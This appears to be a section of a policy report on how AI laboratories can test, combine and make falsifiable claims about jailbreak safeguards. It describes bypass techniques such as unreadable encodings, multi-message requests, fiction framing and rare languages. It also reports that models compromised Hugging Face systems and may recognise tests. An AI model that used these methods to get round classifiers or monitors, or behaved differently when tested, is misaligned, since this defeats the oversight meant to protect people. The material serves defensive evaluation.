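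*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured how seven safeguards worked together around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The safeguards included a classifier, two filters for odd-looking text and two probes of the model's internal activity. An automated attack tailored to each safeguard tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on 74% with no safeguard and on 3% with the classifier. Five of the other six made no measurable difference.

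The classifier blocked nearly everything, so the researchers could learn little from the full stack about how layers combine. They therefore also attacked the other six layers without it. Based on the requests that had got past each of the six separately, the six together should have let through 47%. They let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone, so combining them gave less than half the expected improvement. On a second model, which refuses more readily, the six layers let through 6.3% instead of a predicted 1.3%.

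The six safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. But two runs of the same attack against the unprotected model had a correlation of about 0.62. Most of the overlap seems to arise because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The study found no evidence that any pair of safeguards shared a weakness specific to that pair.

Extra layers also led to more refusals of harmless requests than separate tests had suggested. The researchers expected the full stack to refuse 60% of a set of these requests, but it refused 83%, including 23% of the set that no layer had refused on its own. These requests were designed as counterparts to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

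A second attacker was an AI model that read the replies and rewrote its prompts. It got past the classifier on 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the first attacker, although it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. Both target models were small and old, and every attack was a single message, so these percentages won't apply to a product like Fable 5. Still, the study gives a laboratory good reason to test the complete stack against more than one kind of attacker and to measure its false positives.

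### Changing the design or restricting access

Williams-King and colleagues compare attacks on language models with memory errors in browsers. In both cases the system has no firm boundary between an attacker's data and its owner's instructions, and they argue that a defender can't win by patching such a system. They cite one short phrase that could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. A design like CaMeL's adds that boundary for text that somebody plants in an email or web page.

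The best evidence for a redesign is a patch-and-bypass history in which the bypasses keep sharing a cause that the new design would remove. But the new design will have no track record, and until competent people have attacked it, it deserves no more trust than the untested defenses that researchers later broke.

A laboratory can restrict access to a model even if nobody knows how to fix the flaw. It can limit a dangerous ability to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or postpone a release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI has delayed some releases, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because the models did not yet meet its safety standards. A laboratory might start with narrower restrictions, such as no longer letting customers retrain a model or use it without some of its safeguards, because AISI warns that these options can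 create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

Any restriction burdens legitimate users, so a laboratory that imposes one should announce what evidence would lead it to lift the restriction.

### What has to happen during a delay

Even a safeguard that will eventually fail can gain time. AISI uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate a dangerous ability and when malicious people can use it in practice. Building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so it gets steadily harder to ensure that every such model has good safeguards. But strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can lengthen the buffer. AISI suggests using that time to deploy beneficial applications, strengthen governance and make society more resilient.

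Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and an open model will match it in six months. Safeguards on the first model can keep the ability from most attackers for about six months at best. If hospitals can install the necessary fixes in four months, the delay may prevent most of the damage. If they need a year, they will be exposed for the last six months, even if nobody jailbreaks the first model. If nobody starts on the fixes, the safeguards will delay the attacks by six months, but hospitals will be just as vulnerable when the attacks begin.

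OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies similar reasoning to cybersecurity. It calls the present a "defender's window" and urges governments and companies to give defenders advanced AI and address old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI sells such AI and would profit if they followed this advice, but Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests that defenders can use the time well.

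A laboratory that justifies a safeguard by the delay it provides should name the work that has to be finished during that delay, who will do it and by when. It should also check whether a competitor's poorly protected model already has the ability the safeguard is meant to restrict. If so, the delay may be over.

### Making a claim that can fail

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies also set *risk thresholds*, levels of danger at which they promise to act. Both can depend on a claim about a safeguard, and "our model is robust against jailbreaks" is a poor one, because the company can dismiss any bypass as minor. A laboratory worried about chemical weapons could commit itself to something more definite:

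- **Goal:** no outsider gets usable answers to more than five of ten test questions.
- **Attacker's budget:** up to $20,000 of skilled work and computing, with an ordinary customer account.
- **Finding that withdraws the claim:** one confirmed success within that budget, whoever achieves it.

The laboratory should also decide in advance what it will do when the claim fails, because by then it will have commercial reasons to reinterpret the wording. If it uses a severity grade as the finding, the grade shouldn't drop merely because other tools have improved.

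Published practice is less definite. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" threshold, the same condition also applies during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. But "sufficiently minimized" doesn't specify the attacker's budget a safeguard must withstand, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a particular bypass should stop a release.

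Events have nevertheless changed OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: its models had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there were early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs.

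OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of protection from research to release. According to EconoTimes, models and their safeguards must now pass one review before employees use them and another before public release, and outsiders test the protections against misuse. The Hugging Face incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone can't contain highly capable models. OpenAI now adds monitoring, has its own models try to escape, and doesn't claim that escape is impossible. Weakening the claim was sensible because OpenAI also strengthened the protection.

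OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI doesn't present its documentation as finished safety cases.

Anthropic has published more of the figures that outsiders need to judge its classifiers, including testers' hours and attempts. But nobody can tell from a result like "testers found no universal jailbreak" which finding would lead the company to withdraw a model. Anthropic did take Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but it did so to comply with a government order.

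METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that leading developers' policies contained conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's protections are insufficient. It covered policies from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Companies revise these policies, so anyone relying on a condition should check that it is still in force.

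A developer that sets a condition for withdrawing a claim also needs a way to learn that the condition has been met. AISI attributes part of the recent progress on safeguards to companies' efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly, and suggests bounty programs as one way to catch attacks that are spreading online. OpenAI and Anthropic have such programs for jailbreaks, but Google DeepMind had none as of August 2026. OpenAI employees can also flag safety incidents for possible publication. Disagreements go to the company's Safety Advisory Group. An outside referee would be more convincing, because that group also recommends the safeguards.

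### How far lessons from older fields apply

One objection to learning from browsers and spam filters is that attackers now have AI. AISI's automated attack, for instance, cost a few hundred dollars in queries once the software existed. Defenders can automate too, as Sangfor has, but its record covers threats that people had already identified, so it doesn't show that daily updates would stop an attacker whose software adapts to each one. Figures for attackers' effort that predate these tools should therefore count for little today. The causes of bypasses remain informative for longer, because a classifier that can't read a certain encoding has the same weakness whether a person or a program finds it.

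Another objection is that one successful attack on an AI safeguard could be catastrophic, whereas a spam message is a nuisance. This is a good reason not to copy spam filtering's tolerance for leaks, but some older fields have faced grave failures too. Williams-King and colleagues cite NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to reach 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary professional software. That is about four bugs in the whole program instead of at least 6,000, yet NASA still lost missions to software faults.

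They conclude that formal methods are essential where failure would be catastrophic. But these methods need an exact specification, and nobody can yet write one for a harmless AI answer. Until somebody can, a laboratory facing catastrophic harm has to rely more on restricting access, and may have to leave the dangerous ability out of its products.

AI models also change with every release, which can make an old log misleading. Browsers change every few weeks, but researchers still learned a lot by following them across versions because much of the code stayed the same. Similarly, a safeguard's old log is more informative if its mechanism has stayed the same. But a new model can make even an unchanged classifier less effective. AISI points out that a more capable model might converse with an attacker in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't interpret. A laboratory should rerun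 its old bypasses on each release, commission new adaptive attacks, and treat its old claims as expired until it has the results.

Older fields offer less help when the safeguard has to contain the model itself. The closest precedent Williams-King and colleagues offer is malware that behaves well when it detects an analyst's test machine. It suggests that even a long record of good behavior in tests may be weak evidence about a model that can recognize when it is being tested.

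### From a log to a decision

Suppose the laboratory with the chemical weapons claim runs its model on its own servers, behind a classifier that reads requests and answers. Outside testers, who cost $200 an hour, have found six bypasses that each get the model to answer more than five of the ten questions. The hours counted include those of testers who found nothing.

| Month | Cause | Testing hours since the last bypass | Cost |
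|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A language missing from the training data | 20 | $4,000 |
| 2 | A request spread over several messages | 60 | $12,000 |
| 4 | A harmful answer presented as fiction | 150 | $30,000 |
| 8 | An encoding that the classifier can't read | 160 | $32,000 |
| 9 | A second encoding | 45 | $9,000 |
| 10 | A third encoding | 40 | $8,000 |

The laboratory published its claim in month 5. The first three causes had not returned after their patches, and the latest bypass had cost more than the $20,000 budget. The claim still held after the month-8 bypass, which also cost more than $20,000, but it failed in month 9, when a bypass cost $9,000.

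The six bypasses cost about $15,800 on average, but the average hides how the cost changed. The early patches removed the causes of the bypasses they fixed, but the last three bypasses all work because the model can decode text that the classifier can't. Patching them one at a time could go on indefinitely. These patches are also hurting users, since programmers often send encoded text for innocent reasons, and false positives have risen from 0.05% to 0.3%.

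In month 9 the laboratory withdraws the claim and limits detailed chemistry answers to vetted customers, because a single successful bypass could cause grave harm and it has no lasting fix. It keeps blocking each reported encoding, since doing so takes little effort. It also expects an open model to have similar abilities within six months, so it warns chemical suppliers, who start checking new buyers more carefully.

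For the repair, engineers compare two possible layers on 200 recorded attacks that got past the existing classifier. A second text classifier misses 150 of them, probably because it can't read the encodings either. A probe of the model's internal activity misses 40. The engineers choose the probe, but nobody designed the recorded attacks to fool it, so the laboratory has testers attack the complete system.

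By month 13 the testers have spent 300 hours without a bypass. The rule of three gives an upper limit of one bypass per 100 hours, or an average cost of at least $20,000 per bypass. That isn't enough to restore the old claim, because at that rate someone who spent $20,000 would have a 63% chance of success. Showing that the chance is below 5% would take about 5,800 hours without a bypass and cost nearly $1.2 million.

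The laboratory decides not to pay for that yet. It publishes a weaker claim, that skilled people working by hand would need to spend at least $20,000 on average, and tests automated attacks separately. It continues to restrict detailed chemistry answers to vetted customers. The new claim no longer applies once the laboratory changes the model, the classifier or the probe.
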